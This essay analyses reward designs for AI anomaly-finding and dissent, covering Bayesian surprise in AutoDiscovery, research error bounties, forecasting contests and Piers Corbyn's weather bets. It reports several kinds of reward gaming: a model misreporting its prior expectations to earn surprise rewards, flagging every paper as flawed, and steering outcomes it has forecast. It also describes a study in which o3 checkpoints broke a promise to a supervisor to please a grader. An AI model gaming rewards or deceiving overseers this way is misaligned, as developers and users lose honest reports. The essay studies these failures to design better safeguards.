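Anomaly rewards for AI need a way to detect that a result has upset expectations. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, built a system that takes a dataset, decides for itself what to investigate and looks for results that reverse a language model's own expectations. It deals with one hypothesis as follows:

1. The model proposes an analysis of the data and a hypothesis about what the analysis will find.
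2. The system asks the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, and counts the "true" answers. (It asked GPT-4o 30 times.)
3. The model writes and runs code for the analysis. Other copies of the model interpret the output and check that the code followed the plan.
4. The system shows the model the results and asks the same question the same number of times.
5. If the estimate has crossed 50%, the hypothesis counts as a surprise and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 0.

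Suppose the system asks *n* times in each round and the model answers "true" *k*₁ times before the analysis and *k*₂ times after it. The estimates are

before = (1 + *k*₁) / (2 + *n*)

after = (1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂) / (2 + 2*n*).

The added 1 and 2 stand for one imaginary "true" answer and one imaginary "false" answer, which keep a small sample from producing an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%. If 8 of 10 answers are "true" beforehand, the first estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. If only 1 of 10 is "true" afterwards, the second estimate, which counts all 20 answers, is 10/22, or about 0.45. The estimate has crossed 0.5, so this counts as a surprise.

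The second estimate includes the answers from both rounds, so the earlier opinion keeps half the weight. Agarwal and colleagues treat each estimate as the average of a probability distribution and measure the size of the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which they call Bayesian surprise. In the original version, a change was rewarded only if the estimate crossed 50%, and the size of the surprise didn't affect the reward.

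That threshold works poorly for moderate dissent. Evidence that raised a claim from 5% to 30% would earn nothing, even though it made the claim six times as likely. If the model says "true" once in 30 attempts beforehand, it has to say "true" at least 29 times in 30 afterwards for the change to count as a surprise.

The rewards also determine what the system investigates next. It arranges hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results along its branch, and gives each branch the score

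*s*/*N* + *C*√(2 ln *M* / *N*).

Here *s* is the number of surprises the branch has produced, *N* is the number of times the search has visited it, *M* is the number of visits to the hypothesis above it and *C* is a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises. The second favours branches that the search has rarely visited, so that the search doesn't spend its whole budget on one branch after a lucky result.

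### Surprising to whom?

Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, allowing 500 hypotheses for each. With GPT-4o it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other ways of searching and did best on 17 of the datasets. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, the system did no better than a simpler search that always followed the most rewarding branch, so the tree search is less important than the reward.

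To test the reward, they replaced it with the model's direct opinion of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject then rated 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses, with three people rating each.

| Reward that guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
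| Reversal in the model's estimates | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| Model calls the hypothesis surprising | 11% | 76% | 80% |
| Model calls it interesting | 15% | 74% | 78% |
| Model calls it useful | 21% | 73% | 78% |

The figures are average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking a model whether something is surprising is evidently a bad way to find out. Measuring how its answers change works much better, probably because the change depends on the data as well as the wording of the hypothesis. The raters found the hypotheses from all four rewards equally interesting and useful, so they saw no extra value in the more surprising ones.

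Agarwal and colleagues use the term "domain experts" loosely for their raters. A degree in engineering would have qualified someone to rate hypotheses about freshwater fish, and the typical rater spent about a minute on each. Reassuringly, raters who said they knew the dataset and its subject well were still surprised 62% of the time. Even so, the reward compares the data with one model's expectations, not with a field's consensus. If the model lacks a fact that every specialist knows, it can earn a reward for rediscovering it. Agarwal and colleagues expect this gap to shrink as models' knowledge grows, and suggest giving the model access to the literature.

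A designer could measure surprise directly against expert opinion by asking specialists for their probabilities before the analysis. This would cost far more than querying a model 30 times, but the reward would become a score against the expert consensus on a claim that is resolved the same afternoon.

### Bugs, weak tests and feigned expectations

A programming mistake can produce a very surprising result. Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments on one dataset by hand and judged that about 98% were valid and that about 98% of the programs did what the plan said. Those figures cover all the experiments, and the error rate among the surprising ones could be higher. If 2% of programs are faulty, and half of the faulty ones produce a surprise compared with a tenth of the sound ones, faulty programs would account for about 9% of the surprises. The system also sometimes invented variables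 that were not in the data.

Weak tests are a subtler problem. Most of the surprises were hypotheses that the data failed to support, although the model had predicted they would. Sometimes the hypothesis is false. But if a real effect is small, the dataset may have only, say, a one-in-five chance of revealing it. A system could therefore collect many rewards by proposing sensible hypotheses and testing them badly. Before rewarding a failure to find an effect, the judge should estimate how likely the test was to detect it.

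Fresh data help rule out patterns that arise by chance. If a search tested 500 patterns and none were real, about 25 would still pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, but only about one of those would pass again on new data. Fresh data won't expose a bug, because the faulty program will repeat its mistake. To catch a bug, somebody else has to write the analysis again from the plan.

A model could also learn to misreport its expectations. Agarwal and colleagues used the reward only to choose hypotheses, so it did not train their model to do this. If developers trained a model on the reward, the model could get more of it by answering "false" before an analysis that it expected to succeed. Scoring the first answer as a forecast discourages this only if the bonus for surprise is small. If a model assigns a 75% probability to the data supporting a hypothesis but reports 49%, its Brier penalty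 rises by 0.068 on average, while its chance of a "surprise" rises from 25% to 75%. Misreporting therefore increases its expected reward once the bonus exceeds about 0.14. A safer solution is to take the expectations from a separate model that gets no reward, or from specialists who recorded their forecasts beforehand.

### When one observation is not enough

Some critics think Bayesian surprise is the wrong measure. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, point out that an observer who updates by Bayes's rule gives each new observation less weight as data accumulate. Their example is the J particle, which the physicist Samuel Ting's group discovered in 1974 and which lasted far longer than similar particles. After thousands of ordinary particles, a single long-lived one would barely change a Bayesian observer's beliefs about particle lifetimes, so a major discovery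 would get a very low surprise score.

They also argue that no measure can tell from one observation whether it is informative or a mistake. Their alternative looks at whether a batch of new observations makes the system more predictable. It uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing an input *x* reduces uncertainty about an output *y*:

*I* = *H*(*y*) − *H*(*y* given *x*),

where *H* measures uncertainty. The surprise is the change in the estimated *I* when *m* new observations join the first *n*. Wang and colleagues derive upper and lower limits for the change that would occur if the relationship between *x* and *y* stayed equally informative. Only changes outside those limits count.

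In one set of simulations, *y* was the remainder when *x* is divided by ten. When the simulation explored new values of *x* under the same rule, Bayesian surprise varied erratically, while the new measure stayed within its limits. The new measure fell below its lower limit when the new outputs were random digits and rose above its upper limit when the new region followed a different rule. This distinction is useful for an anomaly reward, which should credit new patterns and not noise. But the measure also exceeded its upper limit when the simulation merely spread its samples very widely, so a high value does not prove a discovery. The simulations were also much simpler than a scientific dispute, where people may disagree about what to measure.

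The complaint about stubbornness applies only partly to AutoDiscovery, because its formula gives the new answers as much weight as the old ones however much data the model has learned from. The complaint does apply when the model starts out completely certain. If all ten of its initial answers are "true", ten "false" answers afterwards lower the estimate to exactly 50%, which is just enough to count as a surprise. A single "true" among the later answers cancels the reward. The original version was therefore least sensitive to evidence against the model's firmest opinions, where correct dissent would be most valuable.

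Agarwal and colleagues revised the method in February 2026. The model now chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or declines to comment. The reward now grows with the change in the average estimate, so evidence that raises the estimate for a claim from 5% to 30% earns a reward. However, a rise from 70% to 95% appears to earn just as much, even though that evidence confirms the existing view instead of pointing out an anomaly. An organiser who wanted to reward only dissent would have to exclude changes that strengthen the existing view.

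They also tested whether the formula was necessary, since the model could combine old and new evidence without it. GPT-4o first put the probability that health is a strong predictor of lifespan at 96%. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its estimate fell to 51%, as if the earlier estimate had not counted. The formula, which averages in the earlier answers, left the estimate at 74%. Without it, a few misleading results could make almost anything look like an anomaly.

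### Bounties for errors in published research

A simpler kind of anomaly is a published conclusion that doesn't follow from the paper's own data or code. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that governments in Europe used to justify austerity. Three years later a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce it for a class assignment and found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries it should have. He didn't need a rival theory of public debt to show that this and two other errors weakened the result. Reinhart and Rogoff maintain that their overall conclusion is sound.

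In February 2024, the psychologist Malte Elson and his colleagues at the University of Bern and elsewhere launched a programme that pays people to look for errors in published research. *ERЯOR*, by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, argues that people discover most such errors by coincidence and that hardly anyone gets rewarded for looking. They modelled the programme on the bounties that software companies offer hackers for reporting security flaws. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, a reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking an influential psychology paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that grows with the seriousness of the errors. The paper's authors get 250 francs for cooperating, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

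The fixed fee pays for a careful check even if it finds nothing, so an honest reviewer has less reason to exaggerate. The bonus encourages exaggeration, because a reviewer earns more by calling an error serious, while the authors earn more if it is minor. As in a debate, someone impartial has to decide between them.

The programme planned to review 100 papers in four years but started slowly. By August 2024, it had selected 134 papers but had author consent for only 17. In July 2025, Elson wrote in a letter published in *The ERROR project* that four reviews were out and that one had found a major error affecting a core conclusion. Four papers are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the need for consent probably skews the sample towards authors who are confident in their work or at least keep their files in order.

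Requiring consent also seriously restricts dissent, because researchers whose paper is shaky can refuse a review. Elson's team requires it partly for goodwill and partly because reviewers need data and code that only the authors have. Reviewers also take a risk, for which a bonus of 2,500 francs is small compensation. Many of those with the right skills are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, whose careers could suffer if they embarrassed someone senior.

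A commenter on Elson's letter suggested that authors might plant errors and split the bounty with a friend. The organisers replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers, and that the programme covers only papers that are already influential. Someone would have to put a mistake in an important paper, wait years for citations and then sacrifice the paper for a few thousand francs. This answer is convincing for people, but it would be less so for an AI system that could write thousands of papers at almost no cost and also earned rewards for finding errors in them.

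### AI error-finders and their false alarms

AI systems have become very good at finding planted errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on economics papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. The best models of February 2026 found about five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell roughly 90-fold over the past year. A journal could now afford to check every paper it publishes, without asking anyone's permission, if the data and code are public.

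The 99% applies to papers with one planted error each. Systems found a smaller share when a paper contained several, and their stated confidence was too poorly calibrated for people to know when they could safely skip checking. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) is a benchmark of 713 cases in which language models inserted errors that undermine a paper's key claims. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which used 100 planted errors, notes that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers.

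It also warns that language models raise false alarms, which its test did not measure. Counting the planted errors a system finds is easy, but counting false alarms requires experts to check every other problem the system reports, some of which will be real mistakes that nobody had noticed.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) suggests how bad the problem can be. It gave three open models the full text of published articles from eight journals and asked whether each article contained clear errors. Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B for more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals. DeepSeek R1 70B answered yes less often, but 58% of its usable answers about a humanities journal were still yes. Some articles presumably did contain errors, so these are not exact false-alarm rates. But the answers depended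 much more on the model than on the journal, which suggests that they had little to do with the articles. These models are much weaker than the best of late 2026.

The value of an error report depends on how often the system flags seriously flawed papers and how often it flags sound ones. Suppose 5% of papers have a serious error and a system flags 99% of those. If it also flags 90% of the sound papers, a flag raises the chance of a serious error from 5% to only 5.5%. For a flag to raise that chance to 30%, the system could flag no more than about 12% of sound papers. A reward that counts only the errors found would push a model towards flagging everything, so developers should penalize each false alarm, as with the fine on failed anomaly claims.

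Even a system that found every error would miss an anomaly like Mercury's orbit, which conflicted with Newton's theory although the observations were sound and the calculations essentially correct. To notice such a conflict, a system has to compare good results with the accepted theory's predictions and report the difference even when it can't find a mistake.

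## Lucky, exaggerated and self-fulfilling dissent

Penalising a model for false alarms stops it from flagging everything. But people and models can still earn credit for dissent without good judgement, by being lucky, exaggerating, choosing convenient claims or influencing the result.

### One big hit

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly forecasting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Such events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. Someone who overreacts to a few striking signs predicts them often, and is therefore more likely to be right when one happens.

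Suppose an extreme event happens on 5% of occasions. Careful forecasters predict 20% of these events and raise a false alarm on 1% of other occasions. Excitable forecasters predict 60% of them and raise a false alarm on 30% of other occasions. If there are equal numbers of each, about three quarters of the people who predict an event are excitable. Yet overall, the excitable forecasters are wrong about 30% of the time and the careful ones about 5%.

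Denrell and Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the economists closest to conventional wisdom on interest rates and inflation were the most accurate overall. Those with one or two spectacular contrarian successes seemed wise but were wrong more often than not. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that forecaster-of-the-year awards could go to "a procession of cranks".

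The blog Daily Speculations objects that the survey data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The objection is fair, because three years contain few independent surprises in interest rates, but the experiments and the arithmetic don't depend on those years. The remedy is to score a forecaster's whole record, including every false alarm.

### How many claims separate skill from luck

A dissenter's logarithmic score against the consensus also measures the evidence that she knows something the experts don't. Her total score over many claims is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability she gave the actual results and the probability the experts gave them. If an observer starts with even odds on whose probabilities are right, a total of ln 20, or 3.0 points, makes the odds 20 to 1 in her favour. At an expected 0.32 points a claim, she would need about 10 resolved claims to reach that total.

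Ten claims are enough only on average. To reach 20 to 1, at least three of the ten must come true. A dissenter whose 30% forecasts are accurate will manage this 62% of the time. If the experts' 5% is accurate, someone who says 30% will manage it only 1.2% of the time, but that is still about 12 of every 1,000 people with no insight.

An organiser who picks the best of 1,000 forecasters therefore needs stronger evidence. If the consensus is right, each forecaster's chance of ever being ahead by a ratio of 20,000 is at most 1 in 20,000, so the chance that any of the 1,000 will ever be that far ahead is at most 1 in 20. The logarithm of 20,000 is 9.9, so a forecaster needs about 31 claims at 0.32 points each to get there. The organiser can save time by ignoring the record that got the winner noticed and scoring her only on new claims, since about ten are then enough again.

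The claims also have to be independent. Thirty-one predictions derived from continental drift would mostly have come true or failed together, so they would have provided little evidence about Alfred Wegener's judgement on anything else.

AI forecasting companies reported large trading profits in 2026. Astral Codex Ten describes one founder whose system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell.

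Luck is a poor explanation for the first result. If Kalshi's prices were accurate, no strategy could increase a trader's expected wealth. Her chance of multiplying her money by 57,000 without adding more would therefore be at most 1 in 57,000. Among 1,000 traders, the chance that anyone would do so is below 2%. Among a million, up to about 17 might, so luck becomes more plausible the more people were trying. A trader with the dissenter's advantage would need only about 34 well-sized bets to do it, if the market were large enough to take them.

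The stock-market result is easier to get by luck. If the portfolio's returns typically vary by 10 percentage points a year, about six in 1,000 such funds with no skill would beat their benchmark by 25 points in any given year. If returns vary by 20 points, about 100 would. Astral Codex Ten concedes that this could be luck, but notes that the company had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

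Neither profit shows how well the systems recognise unpopular truths in science. AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters, and a fast one could make money by reading the news before other traders do.

### Contests that pay only the winner

Contests that reward only the top scorer encourage forecasters to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she gives herself a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 91% instead would raise that to 80%, because she would then win if the event happened.

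The same incentive can hide real dissent. Suppose nineteen experts report 5% and a dissenter believes 30%. If she reports 30%, she wins only if the claim is true. If she reports 4%, she beats them all whenever it is false, so her chance of winning rises from 30% to 70%.

In a large contest, even someone who agrees with the experts can gain by pretending to dissent. Suppose 99 forecasters have all lowered their forecasts to 0%, and the hundredth thinks the true chance is 5%. If she joins them, she gets a hundredth of the prize, but if she reports anything higher, she has a 5% chance of winning all of it.

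*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) works out how far people will exaggerate when they forecast a number, such as economic growth, and a prize goes to whoever comes closest. Each forecaster knows the value that public information suggests and also has a private signal. Her best estimate is a weighted average of the two. If she forecasts a value slightly further from the public one than her best estimate is, she hardly reduces her chance of being right, because she considers values near her best estimate almost equally likely. But fewer rivals forecast that value, so she would share the prize with fewer people.

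If the private signal is *r* times as precise as the public information, an honest forecaster gives it a weight of *r*/(1 + *r*). In a contest with very many entrants, everyone instead gives it a weight of

(√(*r*² + 4*r*) − *r*) / 2.

| Precision of private signal relative to public information | Honest weight on the signal | Weight in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 39% |
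| 1 | 50% | 62% |
| 4 | 80% | 83% |

People with the weakest evidence exaggerate the most. If public information suggests growth of 2%, and a forecaster's own signal, which is a quarter as precise, suggests 6%, the forecaster's honest prediction would be 2.8%, but in a contest they would predict about 3.6%.

Several studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen review found that stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings were too far from the consensus, as this model predicts. Other economists questioned whether the bias in professional forecasts was statistically reliable, because forecasters share many of the same errors. Concern for reputation can also move forecasts towards the consensus, because that is the best strategy for a forecaster who wants to look well informed to an audience that takes her forecast at face value.

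Some contestants exaggerate openly. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He told the site that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Their solution is a lottery. With *n* forecasters, each has a chance of winning equal to

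1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where scores lie between 0 and 1. A suitable score is 1 minus the squared error. Her chance of winning is then a proper score in its own right, so she does best to report her true belief.

If nineteen forecasters say 5% and one says 30%, the dissenter's chance of winning is 7.1% if the claim is true and 4.6% if it is false. If her 30% is accurate, her chance is 5.3% on average, barely above the 5% she would have by copying the others. For contests with many independent claims, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a lottery on each claim and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough claims, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win, but with odds this close it would take about 38,000 claims for her expected lead over a single rival to reach two standard deviations. If their Brier scores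 were compared directly, it would take about 54. Paying everyone according to their scores is therefore better if the organiser can afford it.

Developers create the same kind of contest when they have a model make several forecasts of each event and then train it only on the one that scored best. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true and the model answers 5%, 30% and 55% equally often. The developers keep the 55% answer if the claim is true and the 5% answer if it is false, so they never keep the accurate 30% answer. A model trained to imitate the kept answers would have an average squared error of 0.2725, compared with 0.252 before training and 0.21 for always answering 30%.

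Developers can avoid this problem by training on every attempt and measuring each attempt's reward against the group's average. If they prefer to select whole models, they can compare the models' scores over many claims, then test the highest-scoring model on new claims.

### Choosing what to be scored on

A dissenter who can choose which of her claims count needs very little insight to earn credit. If 5% of rejected claims are true, someone who endorses 14 of them at random has a better-than-even chance of being right at least once, and someone who endorses 45 has a 90% chance. An AI system could endorse thousands in an afternoon. A company could also enter 1,024 systems, each with a different combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. One would get all ten right, and the company could advertise that one.

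Penalties for error discourage forecasters from exaggerating the chances of unlikely claims. Someone who says 30% about claims that are true 5% of the time loses an average of 0.20 points per claim. But the penalties work only if the organiser knows about the failures, so forecasters should register every claim and every competing system before the results are known, and the organiser should score all of them.

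If the organiser rewards forecasters for their total score against the consensus, letting them skip claims does no harm, because skipping a claim earns zero, the same as agreeing with the experts. Rewarding the average score would again give forecasters a reason to skip claims. If a forecaster has one claim worth 0.32 points and another worth 0.05, reporting both raises her total to 0.37 but lowers her average to 0.185, so she would report only the first. Requiring everyone to answer a fixed set of questions prevents this and makes forecasters easier to compare. But it doesn't reward anyone for noticing a question that nobody else thought to ask, so an organiser might need to reward people separately for proposing good questions.

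Vague wording lets a dissenter decide afterwards what she meant. CAWCR's *How do I verify worded forecasts?* (2003), from an Australian weather and climate research centre, cites a 1997 study by Ian and Nils Jolliffe in which two assessors checked the same worded weather forecasts and reached substantially different conclusions, though each thought they were unbiased. Left Foot Forward (2015) quotes a forecast by Piers Corbyn, whose weather bets Hanson praised, that temperatures "could" beat 24°C or 25°C and even approach 27°C in some spots. Because the forecast said only "could", no temperature would have proved it wrong.

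A useful registration therefore includes a probability, a deadline, the exact measurement that will settle the claim and the person or body that will judge it. It should also record the consensus at the time, or the dissenter may later claim that everyone was against her. For cold fusion, registering a prediction of a specific amount of excess heat from a specific apparatus would have stopped believers from counting any odd result with palladium as a success.

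### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. That assumption holds for forecasts about whether continents move, but not always for forecasts about whether a laboratory will confirm a new effect by 2030, because a respected system's forecast could persuade a funder to pay for the experiment. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that influence their own outcomes.

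Suppose a claim's chance of confirmation is 21% plus three tenths of whatever probability the forecaster publishes. If she publishes 30%, the chance becomes 30%, so that is the only forecast that will be accurate once people have read it. Neither way of paying her makes it her best report:

| Payment | Best report | Chance of confirmation that results |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 15% | 25.5% |
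| Brier score against a 5% consensus | 49% | 36% |

With the plain Brier score, she gains by making the result more predictable. Her forecast is less accurate, but a lower chance of confirmation also leaves less uncertainty. Subtracting the consensus's score is harmless when forecasts don't influence the outcome, but here it reverses the incentive. If she exaggerates, her own score falls, but the experts' score falls further because the chance of confirmation moves away from their 5%, so she earns points by making their forecast less accurate.

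In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast generally doesn't match what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no claims on which a forecast has limited influence, they showed how to design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to an accurate one. They also proved that this is impossible when there are more than two outcomes.

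A simpler remedy is to keep a random selection of forecasts sealed until their claims are settled, and pay only for those. A sealed forecast can't influence a funder. The organiser can't use the sealed forecasts in the meantime but can still publish the rest. The forecaster must not know beforehand which ones will be sealed, or she could use the published ones to influence the outcomes that the sealed ones predict.

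Sealing a forecast doesn't stop the forecaster from influencing the result after she has filed it. If she gives a claim 30% against a consensus of 5%, she scores 2.1 points more if the judge rules the claim true than if the judge rules it false. If she gives it 90%, the difference is 5.1 points, so the boldest dissenters have the most to gain from influencing the result. An AI system that runs experiments could choose the analysis most likely to confirm its own forecast. Someone else should therefore run the decisive test, ideally without knowing what the system predicted.

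### Learning to please the grader

A forecaster who can't change the facts may still be able to influence the grader. An AI system could learn to do this during training, because its reward depends directly on the grader's verdict and only indirectly on the truth. As long as the grader is right, a model that has learned to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that has learned to give correct answers.

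Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish the two. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards one behavior and users or company leaders who want the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the two copies behave differently, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or the people.

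Using a prompt to tell the model about the grader would have been simpler but less reliable. In some tests, models recognised that someone was checking their loyalty and sided with the users because they expected the grader to reward that.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

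| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one case, the late version asked itself "Would grader mark that as a pass?" and decided to break its promise.

A similar trend appeared in harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and a fictional EU law. Preferences among the other three changed much less, so the models had not simply become more obedient to authority in general. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and uneven in the other two, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

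This is strong evidence that training on a grader's verdicts can make a model more inclined to do what it believes the grader rewards, even against its developers' wishes, at least in programming. It doesn't show whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The experiment didn't test scientific forecasts, and its figures don't describe the behaviour of the released o3, which had further training.

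An outcome reward could have the same effect, because someone still has to record the outcome. If the resolver is a language model that reads the scientific literature, a forecaster could learn which claims the resolver tends to accept and how to word them. The forecaster might then drop a correct dissent because it predicts that the resolver will follow the textbooks. Developers could use several resolvers and have people thoroughly check a random sample of verdicts. They could also adapt the test by training one copy of the forecaster to believe that the resolver favours textbook answers and another to believe that it favours recent measurements. If the two copies give different answers to a settled question, the model is predicting the resolver.

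### Piers Corbyn's weather bets

Corbyn is a difficult case for any of these rewards because he was a dissenter who usually won his bets. Hanson asked in 1990 whether Corbyn had earned the right to be considered, and why Britain shouldn't use the odds on his bets for its agricultural policy. Over six months, Corbyn had won 80% of about 150 bets, with an average return of more than 90%. Hanson put the chance of doing this by luck between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were.

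If the bets were similar in size and odds, those returns imply that the bookmaker gave each one about a 42% chance. With 150 independent bets, a record as good as Corbyn's would be almost impossible without skill. But bets on the same month's weather tend to win or lose together. If each month counts as one bet, he won six in a row, which would happen by luck about once in 180 attempts. Among 1,000 amateur forecasters, five or six would do as well by luck.

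Corbyn may also have outperformed only historical averages, not the experts. Andy Yeatman of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, wrote in Times Higher Education's *Met. Office and Piers* (1997) that the office advised the bookmaker William Hill using only historical weather data, never its own forecasts, though this may not have been true in 1990. Yeatman added that he knew of no published accuracy figures for Corbyn's forecasts, but he was writing about a competitor.

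Later evidence on his weather forecasts is mixed. A 2001 study in the Journal of Atmospheric and Solar-Terrestrial Physics checked the periods of damaging gales he had predicted for Britain from October 1995 to September 1997. It found that he did better than chance on balance, though least so in winter, when gales are most common. The Register's *Renegade weatherman drops his kimono* (2009), a sympathetic account, reports that bookmakers had banned him from betting on his own forecasts. The ban suggests that he could still beat their odds, but it also ended the most public test of his skill.

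His critics point to clear misses, including a forecast of a white Easter in 1989. The Independent's *Haven't the foggiest?* mentions another miss that competitors cited, a forecast of "raging weather" in September 1997. Ian and Nils Jolliffe placed most of his forecasts in a grey area, where the verdict would depend on how generous the assessor was.

Some of his forecasts were precise enough to score. McCarthy (2012), in *The weatherman caught in a media storm*, reports that Corbyn gave an 80% chance that the coming May would be the coldest in 100 years in east and south-east England. The historical chance was about 1%, so a correct forecast would have gained him 4.4 points. The month was close to average, so he would have lost 1.6. A forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five, so this miss alone proves little, but a few dozen forecasts like this would have shown whether he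 was any good.

Corbyn also dissented on climate change and COVID-19. In 2015 Left Foot Forward quoted a statement on his website that the world was "now cooling not warming". That year was the warmest on record at the time. During the pandemic he called the virus a hoax and the vaccines dangerous. Someone who trusted him on these subjects because of his weather bets would have been misled.

How much credit earned in one subject should count in another depends on how closely people's scores in the two are correlated. Suppose a forecaster is three standard deviations above average on monthly weather. If the correlation between weather and virology scores is 0.2, the best guess is that she will be 0.6 standard deviations above average on virology. If the correlation is zero, her weather record shouldn't count towards virology. Organisers could estimate these correlations from people who have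 forecast both subjects. Until they have done so, they should keep a separate score for each subject.

Betting markets don't keep such scores separate, because money won by betting on the weather buys just as many bets on the climate as any other money. Under Hanson's design, someone who was wrong would eventually lose that money, but on a question that is slow to resolve, they could influence the price for years.

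Corbyn's secrecy makes it harder to judge whether his credit for forecasting gales should extend to the climate. He says his method uses the influence of the Sun and Moon on the weather, but McCarthy reports that he declined to disclose it in detail. An organiser can score gale forecasts without those details, but would need them to tell whether whatever helped Corbyn predict gales has any bearing on the climate.
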